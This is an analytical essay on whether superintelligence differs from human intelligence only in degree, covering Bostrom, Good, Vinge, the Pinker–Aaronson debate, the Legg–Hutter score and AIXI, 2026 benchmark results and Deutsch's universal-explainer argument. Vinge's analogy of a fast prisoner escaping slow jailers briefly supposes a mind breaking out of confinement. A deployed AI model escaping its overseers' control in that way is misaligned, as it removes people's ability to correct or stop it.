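# Whether superintelligence differs from human intelligence only in quantity, and whether it would have magical consequences

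## The claims in dispute and the terms they use

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and many later writers have kept it. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence would think much as people do, with more speed and memory, or would have thoughts and powers that people could never share.

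As of December 2026 nobody has built a superintelligence, though AI systems already do some work at or past the limit of human experts. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists among recent results a proof that solutions to certain equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, a computer-checked proof of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

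### Five claims that people argue as one

One side of the dispute argues that a superintelligence would have more of what humans already have, namely pattern recognition and data mining, and would rest on the same kind of consciousness. This side therefore considers talk of a mind beyond human understanding, with almost magical powers, to be confused, and says it holds up progress. The other side argues that, just as human abilities are beyond chimpanzees, a mind with enough extra intelligence would have thoughts and powers that are beyond humans.

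There are at least five separate claims in this exchange:

1. A superintelligence would have only more of what humans have.
2. What it would have more of is pattern recognition, running on a consciousness of the kind humans share.
3. It would be beyond human understanding.
4. Its powers would look like magic.
5. Believing that it would be incomprehensible and magical obstructs progress.

One of these claims can be true without the other. If engineers copied a human brain into software and ran the copy a million times faster than the original, Bostrom estimates that it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The copy would differ from a person only in speed, so "only more of what humans have" would be true of it. But people who returned the next day to a thousand years' worth of new ideas would have trouble telling the results from magic, at least in fields where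 only a lack of thinking had held back progress.

A mind could also be incomprehensible without being especially powerful. Kevin Kelly, who writes the technology blog The Technium, holds that intelligence is "only one factor in progress". If he is right, a mind full of concepts no human can follow might still have to wait years for a laboratory result. Genewein and colleagues take the prospect of superintelligence seriously but say that it need not be omnipotent. They do not assume that it could cure ageing or build Dyson spheres, vast structures for collecting the energy of a star.

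The claim about pattern recognition and consciousness goes further, because someone can hold that a superintelligence would have only more of the human ingredients and still disagree about what those ingredients are. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about superintelligence, listed the mechanisms of intelligent systems in an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Pattern-matching is one of several on his list, along with search and scripts. A machine might also outperform every human at every task without being conscious, and so have more of the human abilities but not the human experience.

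The fifth claim is about the effects of a belief, which can be harmful even if the belief is true. Pinker argues that taking a single quantity called intelligence and extrapolating it with a "comic-book prefix" is not a productive way to deal with AI. *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that the word "superintelligence" encourages fatalism, because nobody can plan against a mind whose thoughts nobody can conceive, whereas "super-equipped intelligence" describes a problem that engineers can work on. The risk of fatalism may be a good reason to hope that a superintelligence would be comprehensible, but it isn't evidence that it would be.

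The same essay also shows that a superintelligence could be dangerous even if it differs from human intelligence only in quantity. Its author expects that familiar kinds of malfunction, multiplied by scale and speed, could do damage across a civilisation before anyone notices. Many people who believe a superintelligence would be incomprehensible would rate the danger no higher than this.

Pinker also makes the more basic objection that one can define "superintelligence", just as one can define "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", without bringing it into existence. That is true, but the three comparisons are not alike. Logic alone rules out a square circle, while ruling out a perpetual motion machine takes physics. Bostrom's definition is not self-contradictory, so an opponent needs a physical or similar reason why performance could not reach that level.

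### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

The modern discussion starts with the British mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The paper became famous for its argument that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

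Good's summary of the paper contains both sides of the later dispute. He wanted to take "more of the magic out of the brain" by explaining thought through assemblies of nerve cells, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry that this theory would partly explain. He thought people would probably build it in their own image. Other machines would design the later ones, and Good asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Those later machines might therefore be nothing like us.

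Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, drew the line in a different place. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a faster clock. Even the weak kind worried him. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do; over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. For the strong kind he offered a dog. Run a dog's mind at very high speed, and would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight? (Vinge also argued that the future beyond such minds is unknowable, and "the Singularity" was his name for the point where old models fail.)

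The dog example gives reasonable support to the claim that speed is not everything. It gives less support to the claim that something is above humans as humans are above dogs, because that claim is a premise of the analogy. The other side denies it, on the grounds that people can write, calculate and follow a procedure of any length, while dogs can do none of this, and that this may have been the last big step.

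Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does, such as holding a real-time conversation. In his 2014 wording, which *AI as IA (2025)* quotes in full, a superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Both definitions leave open how a superintelligence works and whether it has conscious experience.

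*AI as IA* remarks that writers typically explain superintelligence in terms of general human intelligence, with "super" meaning just more of the same. Bostrom's definition does not require this, because it measures what a system achieves, and a system could achieve it by familiar or alien methods. Writers also disagree about how capable a superintelligence must be. Genewein and colleagues mean a system more capable than large organisations of humans, which is a much higher threshold than outperforming the best individual.

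Bostrom also divides superintelligence into three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects which together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times the Earth's population and, in proportion, hundreds of thousands of living Einsteins.
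- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. As *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, points out, it need not be any faster or better at the things humans already do.

Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must happen in order. Having many minds helps with jobs that can be split into parts. Bostrom suspects that quality matters for problems whose parts depend on one another too heavily to be solved separately, though he admits that the notion is unclear because nobody has encountered a mind of higher quality than the best human ones.

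He then distinguishes direct reach from indirect reach. A mind's direct reach is what it can do as it stands, while its indirect reach includes whatever it could do by first building something more capable. Any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so their indirect reaches are equal. Human intelligence has the same indirect reach, provided that people can eventually build some kind of superintelligence. This equality is weak, because whatever finally solves the problem is not human. Nearly all the interesting disagreements are about direct reach.

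### Algorithms, Turing machines and universal computers

The best argument that human minds have no ceiling comes from the theory of computation, and it needs three ideas.

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions, each simple enough to follow without judgement. The long multiplication children learn at school is an example.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that breaks such procedures into their smallest parts. It has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head sits on one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For every combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules gives either a symbol to write, a direction to move and a state to enter, or an instruction to stop.

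A machine can add one to a binary number using a table with a single working state. The head starts on the rightmost digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0, moves one square left and repeats the process. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. For example, if the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary, the machine changes the last two digits to 0, then changes the 0 on their left to 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve.

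Different tasks need different tables, but Turing proved that a single machine, with one suitable table, can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate that machine step by step. Such a machine is called a universal computer, and it can run any program given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is one, apart from the limit on its memory. Computer scientists generally accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out every algorithm. Nobody can prove the thesis outright, because "algorithm" began as an informal notion, but no one has found a counterexample.

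A person with a pencil, a table of rules and unlimited paper can do everything the head of a Turing machine does, so in that idealised sense a human being is a universal computer. Bostrom accepts this, but remarks that somebody with an IQ of 85 could learn to do it and would still presumably never come up with general relativity alone. The physicist David Deutsch makes universality part of an argument that people can understand anything that can be understood. Universality alone doesn't establish that conclusion, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. For example, a clerk who works through the rules of a theorem-proving program by hand may produce a proof about triangles without learning what it is about.

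### Three tests of a difference in kind

Two minds that could in principle compute the same things can still be very unequal in other ways, so "a difference in kind" can mean at least three things.

Reach in principle is the range of problems a mind could solve given unlimited time, memory and patience. For example, a person could in principle work out whether White can force a win at chess. The usual rules on draws ensure that every game ends, so the person could write out every possible line of play and work backwards from the final positions. This would take more paper than the Earth could hold, but the definition ignores physical limits. By this standard, a superintelligence would differ in kind from a human only if it could solve something that an immortal human with endless paper could not. *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* uses this standard and denies that anything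 could meet it. It argues that intelligence works in exactly eight modes, because its author cannot conceive of a ninth. But it would seem that way to a human author even if a ninth existed. Universal computation supports the same conclusion much better, as long as thinking is a form of computation.

Reach in practice is the range of problems a mind can solve with the time, memory and energy it has. Suppose someone is asked to factor a 300-digit number that is the product of two secret primes of about 150 digits each. The simplest method is to try every possible divisor up to the square root, which means about 10<sup>150</sup> candidates. At one division per second, this would take about 10<sup>150</sup> seconds, and the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old. Better methods need far fewer steps, but still far too many for a person to finish in a lifetime with pencil and paper.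 Factoring the number is therefore within human reach in principle but outside unaided human reach in practice. Bostrom's quality superintelligence is distinguished by its reach in practice, since it can do things that humans *in practice* cannot. Proving that humans are universal computers would therefore not rule it out.

Reach of understanding is the range of ideas a mind can grasp, including those it could not have discovered on its own. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity, and physics students now learn it in a course or two, though hardly any of them would have discovered it. A superintelligence might likewise discover ideas that no human ever would and then teach them to humans.

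Being able to check an answer is not enough to pass this test. If a machine gives the two factors of the 300-digit number, a person can confirm them in a matter of days with one long multiplication, about 22,500 products of single digits, without learning how the machine found them. The essay on super-equipped intelligence maintains that any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner "given sufficient time". Whether an explanation counts as within human understanding then depends heavily on how much time is allowed. One that takes ten thousand years to follow would count if lifespans are ignored, even though no human will live long enough to understand it.

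## Whether intelligence forms one scale that continues past humans

The claim that a superintelligence would differ from people only in quantity assumes that intelligence is a quantity and that it can be higher than it has been in any human. If there is no such quantity, "more of the same" and "far above us" have no clear meaning. Pinker holds roughly this view, and set it out in the summer of 2022 in a debate with Aaronson, who thinks a superintelligence is at least possible.

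### The thousandfold Einstein

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes an essay by Pinker on whether bigger versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, would lead to artificial general intelligence. Pinker thought the question was ill-conceived because he considered "general intelligence" meaningless. He found most accounts of it either circular ("smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" undefined) or mystical, treating it as a kind of power to solve any problem.

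Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic can be clever for a team that wants to win and stupid for a team that wants to lose on purpose, and a tactic that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than superintelligence.

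This argument leaves out the general ability to work out how to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is. A tactic is good or bad only relative to a goal, but a coach who can work out how to win can usually also work out how to lose, and can adjust when the rules change. Pinker's definition allows for a system that is good at achieving many goals in many environments. It doesn't settle whether those abilities can be added up into a single amount, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

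Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition either, so he gave an example. Imagine an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would do the thinking that Einstein would have done in a thousand years at his peak. If thinking is computation, a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein's brain would be enough. Add sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, let thousands of copies talk to each other, and the original humans would have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out the results. He concluded that such a system would plainly count as superintelligence, and that whether anyone can build one is an engineering question. He allowed that a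 sceptic could still say that all progress so far has brought us 0% of the way there.

Pinker replied that in many areas Einstein was no Einstein. He was not at his best in quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could prevent humanity's self-destruction. Bertrand Russell's plan for peace was to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to such a government. A machine that produced advice like this in seconds would not obviously deserve the name of superintelligence. For Pinker, brilliance is an engineered system that does particular things in particular ways, and speed does not turn it into an all-round power. (He also argued that a constant speed-up hardly helps with searches that grow exponentially, and that experiments would hold science to their own pace.)

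Aaronson complained of a "switcheroo" on the search point. The simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding short cuts through the space of possible theories, and also has extra speed. Aaronson had chosen a copy of a real person so that nobody could say he was assuming an impossible talent.

I think they are right about different comparisons. The fast Einstein is at least as good as the real one at every purely intellectual task the real one could do, and much quicker, so we can rank it above him without a scale. But Pinker's examples show that we can infer little from this about other comparisons. For example, whether the fast Einstein ranks above Jane Austen depends on how much weight we give physics relative to novels.

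### Why g cannot serve as the scale

Psychologists have a single measure of general intelligence, called g. They derive it from the correlations between mental tests, since people who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others. This general factor accounts for a large part of the differences between people. Because Pinker has defended g as a sound statistical measure, the blogger Sarah Constantin asked why it should stop being meaningful above the highest human score. Aaronson relayed her question in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*.

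Pinker answered that g measures differences among humans within the narrow range humans occupy. It exists because the scores happen to correlate, probably because some brains are in better overall condition than others. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars, or to the total score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may on average be better at fencing and shooting too, but the total score doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody could use it to design a superathlete.

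The correlation between abilities does not hold in machines. Pinker observed that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when short programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person and older AI methods did very well on vocabulary and analogy questions. None of those programs could drive a car. Language models are far more capable, but the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the models' scores above the human average on IQ tests do not establish human-level general intelligence.

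A second defect of IQ as a scale for machines is that it gives a person's position relative to a population, with the mean set at 100. A score of 1,000 would therefore not describe ten times as much of anything as a score of 100. For this reason, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for an absolute measure that would cover people, dogs and software.

So Pinker is right about g, but that isn't enough to support his conclusion about superintelligence. A machine could outperform people at everything they care about even if no human test went high enough to measure its ability.

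### What the two men meant by "coherent"

Pinker compares superintelligence with superpowers. He argues that people can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and near-invulnerability, and would recognise Superman if they met him, without it following that a single advanced physiology produces all these abilities. Nor does it follow that athletes would gain them by taking enough steroids, though steroids do increase strength. Machines that fly and machines that see X-rays both exist, but they use different technologies. The concept of a "superpower" would be useless to an engineer working on either, and Pinker thinks the same of "superintelligence".

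Aaronson took "coherent" to mean that people could recognise the thing if they saw it. Two of Pinker's comparisons, the miracle and the perpetual motion machine, pass that test. Pinker seemed to have moved from calling superintelligence unrecognisable to calling it unrealisable. Pinker rejected the test because someone could also claim to recognise a square circle by its four equal sides and constant distance from the centre. He had meant that the word "superintelligence" corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world and comes from "our own unconstrained imagination".

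Aaronson had a good counterexample to the idea that very different abilities must have separate sources. A nineteenth-century sceptic, told about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and doing hard calculations, could have asked why one machine should do all these unrelated things. But all of them turned out to be computation. The example does not show that the abilities we call intelligence also share a source, only that nobody can tell from a list of abilities alone whether they do.

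He also gave a reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and scarce energy all limited brain size, and evolution never selected for skill at algebraic number theory. It would be a strange coincidence if brains that developed under these constraints had come close to the physical limit for understanding. Pinker does not answer this argument in his remarks about mechanisms.

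### Pinker's expectations four years later

Pinker used driving to illustrate how hard it would be for machines to surpass humans at "everything". Driving has a simple goal and only three degrees of freedom in its output. He said he would have expected machines to have surpassed people at it already, but that this now looked "years if not decades away". Aaronson thought the best self-driving prototypes, such as Waymo's, were already very close to human drivers in safety, at least as taxis in a well-mapped city.

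Waymo now runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, and by its own analyses, its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. It opened freeway rides to the public only after it had started service in cities. So for city streets, at least, "years" was about right and "decades" was too pessimistic. Driving also fits Pinker's view that success comes from engineering aimed at one problem, since Waymo's system only drives.

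Pinker's broader expectation of better gadgets has held up less well. In 2022 he asked why anyone would care whether the best autonomous driver was also a good babysitter, and proposed building the best possible translator, the best possible protein-folding predictor and so on. Much of the progress since then has come from models that do many jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents one model as a leader in software engineering, cybersecurity, science, web browsing and professional work. Pinker had also remarked that nobody used GPT-3 to write a legal brief except to show off how well it could fake one. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) now compares general models on a benchmark covering eleven fields, including law, chip design, biology and quantitative trading.

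One training method has produced a wide range of abilities in a single system, which Pinker gave his readers little reason to expect in 2022. None of this proves that intelligence is a single quantity.

### Kelly's missing ladder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), Kelly objects to charts, like one in Bostrom's book, that plot intelligence on a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at the low end, a genius near the high end and a machine beyond the top. He traces this picture to the old view of evolution as a ladder, with fish below reptiles and humans at the top. Every species alive today comes from an equally long unbroken line of survivors, so biologists now draw a disk with all living species around the rim.

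He then argues that if intelligence had one dimension, it should be possible to rank eight very different animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, from least to most intelligent. Nobody has a measurement that does this. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is dim in other respects. On this view, human intelligence is one specialised bundle of abilities among a vast number of possible ones, and machines will be "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

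The animal test counts against a complete ranking of minds but does not rule out a partial one. Two animals may be impossible to rank because each is better than the other at something, while a third is better than both at everything on the list.

The Technium also argues against that possibility because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many things, but none of them very well. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

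This argument works well for physical machines. A crane that also had to swim and thread needles would have to carry parts that got in each other's way. Software has less of this problem, because one program can call another. A general system that hands its chess positions to a chess program plays as well as that program, though it needs some extra storage and a little more time. Trade-offs remain for any fixed amount of computing power, but a machine need not have the same amount as a brain.

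### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter published a normative model of general intelligence in 2007. The model is a mathematical version of their informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Pinker's definition is very close to this one, but he wrote in 2022 that no logician had ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence.

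An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern if the rewards come at the right moments.

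The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

where the symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
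- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a particular universal computer, the reference machine, which someone has to choose in advance.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for all the environments in E, and Υ is the total.

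The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of an environment. Each extra bit of program halves it. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. The reason for favouring simple ones is Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, and then 58. Answering 58 on an intelligence test is marked wrong, so the test in effect rewards people for preferring the simpler rule, and the score rewards the same preference across infinitely many environments.

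Legg and Hutter's measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores badly because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, and a version that keeps two steps of history scores higher still. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, so they wonder whether a human would score very far above some learning algorithms.

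Weights like 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> can also serve as probabilities. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction, proposed this use in the 1960s. Under his universal prior, hypotheses with shorter programs are more likely before any evidence comes in. Hutter based an ideal agent, AIXI, on this prior. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by the prior. After each observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then works through all possible future sequences of actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

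AIXI is defined so that no agent can score higher. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute K for every input, and even if K were known, the planning would take far too long. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the end of the scale, which real systems can approach from below, though the brute-force methods need enormous increases in computing power for each small gain. They also stress that AIXI has the highest weighted average reward across environments, but not the highest reward in every one.

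This formal scale answers two of the objections above. Intelligence can be a single quantity that ranks squirrels, people and machines together. Kelly suspects that believers in superintelligence assume the scale goes up forever, but it need not, since all the scores here lie below 1.

### How the choice of reference machine changes the order

The problem is that the weights depend on the reference machine. Suppose there are only three tasks, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, which gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. On a second reference machine, the first task needs 2 bits and the second only 1, so their weights swap. Agent A is excellent at the first task and poor at the others, while agent B is fairly good at all three. The table adds agent C, which beats both at every task.

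| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5125 | 0.5625 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.775 | 0.7375 |

A's sum on the first machine is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, just ahead of B. On the second machine it is 0.225 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.35, far behind B. The agents are the same in both cases, but the two machines, though both universal computers, differ in which task counts as simple. C comes first on both machines, and would with any positive weights.

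Switching universal machines changes K by at most the length of an interpreter, a fixed program that lets one machine simulate the other. Computer scientists often regard the choice of machine as harmless because this change is small compared with the complexity of a very long string. In the score, however, K is an exponent, so a 100-bit interpreter could change a weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>. Legg and Hutter admitted that the order of agents can depend on the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

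Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a poor choice of reference machine can make AIXI perform badly. They describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, and pays zero reward forever after the first departure from it. An agent that keeps to the policy never finds out whether departing would really end its rewards. If the reference machine has a very short program for this environment, AIXI will follow the policy, however mediocre, unless the rewards it expects from doing so are already close to zero. AIXI built on such a machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, for any computable policy, even "do nothing", some reference machine gives it almost the maximum score.

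They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". The machines in these proofs are contrived, and allowing only natural machines would exclude them, but nobody has yet found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Requiring a short interpreter between the new machine and some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine.

Agent C can beat A and B at everything only because the list of tasks is short. Leike and Hutter also prove that, over the full set of computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. For every agent, some environment rewards that agent and punishes its rival. For example, the thousandfold Einstein would lose to a stone in a world that rewarded only keeping still.

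Bostrom's definition needs the words "of interest" because no mind is better than humans in all possible worlds. A mind could still be better than humans at virtually everything people want done in this world, and we could make that comparison with a list of tasks, without weighting them against each other. This is why, unlike Pinker, I don't conclude from the lack of a single scale of intelligence that superintelligence is incoherent.

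### DeepMind's yardstick and "strange intelligence"

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, similarly use the score to support the idea of a continuum and then define their terms by comparison with people. They define artificial general intelligence as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It must do this on virtually all tasks that matter to people, which excludes AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

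The imaginary experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without this condition, the standard would keep rising as people acquired better tools, and the experts could even build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. The paper also considers calling a system superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it makes almost no difference to its performance, but says this might set the bar much higher.

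Nobody could run the comparison as described, but for some problems a whole research field's record gives a fair idea of what such a group achieves. Like Bostrom's definition, this one doesn't specify how the system would do it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a system of this kind is the likely outcome. They too define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they argue that any weighting of those goals and environments is arbitrary. If a system scores 3.56 under Model X, it will score very differently under some equally plausible Model Y. The toy case above is a small example of this, and Leike and Hutter's theorems give the general result.

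They call human-like minds "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence is superhuman in some areas and poor in others. It may show great insight and then make a mistake that few humans would, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. One such mistake doesn't show that the system is stupid, any more than optical illusions show that people are. Likewise, one brilliant result doesn't show that it is good at anything else. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ.

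That last prediction is weaker than the rest. A different architecture is a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but not to expect the weaknesses to stay below the human level. A pocket calculator does arithmetic quite differently from a person and is worse at some sums than others, but people can't beat it at any of them.

### Tests on ordinary work

The models of late 2026 are strange in this sense. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. But when the research group Epoch AI tested the same model on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, it averaged 65%, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

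Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, again grading the work by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met that standard on any task. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

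Most people would also fail to do the work of an Epoch researcher, so these results do not place the models below the median human. They do show that a model can score almost perfectly in mathematics and still be mediocre at planning research, which would be surprising in a person.

The same tests give real examples of the toy case. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone Astra has 164 and Fable 167. Kan and colleagues compare the successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, and put Astra first on their eleven fields, even though they call it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, and deliberately left out government and real estate. Hong finds the two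 models roughly level on Epoch's index, but Fable is 17 points ahead on Epoch's own work. Each ranking measures performance on the tasks behind it, and there is no further fact about which model is more intelligent overall.

Under a definition of superintelligence that covers virtually all domains, both models still fall short because of their weakest areas, and higher scores in mathematics will not change that. Those weak areas can improve quickly. Fable's average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% for version 5.1 to about 82% for version 5.2 within weeks, if the two rounds are comparable, while Astra's stayed at 65%.

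## The argument that human minds can already understand anything

A machine could beat people at every task they care about and still be able to teach them every idea it has. David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks this would be true of any superintelligence. His 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* is the best-known argument that human understanding has no limit.

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating knowledge as a set of explanations, meaning guesses about how the world is from which the observed facts follow. The details of a good explanation are hard to change without spoiling it. The physicist Howard Barnum, in a 2012 review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, calls such explanations fragile. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A storyteller could substitute another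 god with another grievance and explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but it implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

A universal explainer is a mind that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood. Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, and that an artificial general intelligence would be one too and could create and understand the same explanations.

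### The argument in six steps

Deutsch makes his case in the book and in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program given enough time and memory.
2. The only limits its hardware imposes are therefore limits of speed and memory.
3. People can extend both with whatever technology a rival mind uses. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it to speed up their own thinking.
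4. A rival might have special hardware for some kind of insight, but that hardware can only be more computation, and people could add an equivalent.
5. People already have the software for creating and understanding explanations, and there is no higher grade of it.
6. So no explanation that another mind can understand is closed to humans.

Deutsch illustrates the point about special hardware with a person born without the part of the brain that produces love. That part sends electrical signals to its neighbours and changes the concentrations of certain chemicals. A device that computed the right signals and chemical changes would do the same job, and the person could fall in love. Deutsch thinks the same would be true of a missing part that supplied mathematical insight.

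Deutsch gives much less support for the claim about software. He tells Patel that half of his case concerns hardware and half concerns software, but most of the second half is about special hardware again. In the book he allows that there might be several levels of universality on the way to a universal explainer. He knows of no plausible argument for them, so he tentatively assumes that humans acquired full universality in one jump.

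### The charge of supernaturalism

In the book, Deutsch argues against Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who has suggested that some of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Rees made a similar comparison using Einstein's ideas in the New Statesman (2010), and guessed that we would first reach such a limit in trying to understand our own brains.

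Deutsch replies to Rees that if humans lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If humans lack something else, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He considers belief in a realm that only superhumans can explain no more justified than belief in myths such as Persephone's.

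The second half of the dilemma doesn't work as it stands. If aliens understand something that humans can't, it still has an explanation, so the world is explicable, though not to everyone. Lightning, for example, isn't supernatural even though no chimpanzee can understand the theory of it.

Deutsch makes the point better in the interview, where he argues that anyone who says something is impossible must explain why. Mathematicians have a proof that some propositions are undecidable; they didn't conclude it because expecting an answer to everything seemed arrogant. Without such a reason, Deutsch says, one could just as well claim that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago. Rees offers a possibility but no mechanism, so this is a fair complaint against anyone who is confident that closed concepts exist. But it isn't evidence that they don't exist, and Deutsch concedes that no experiment could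 refute his own view either.

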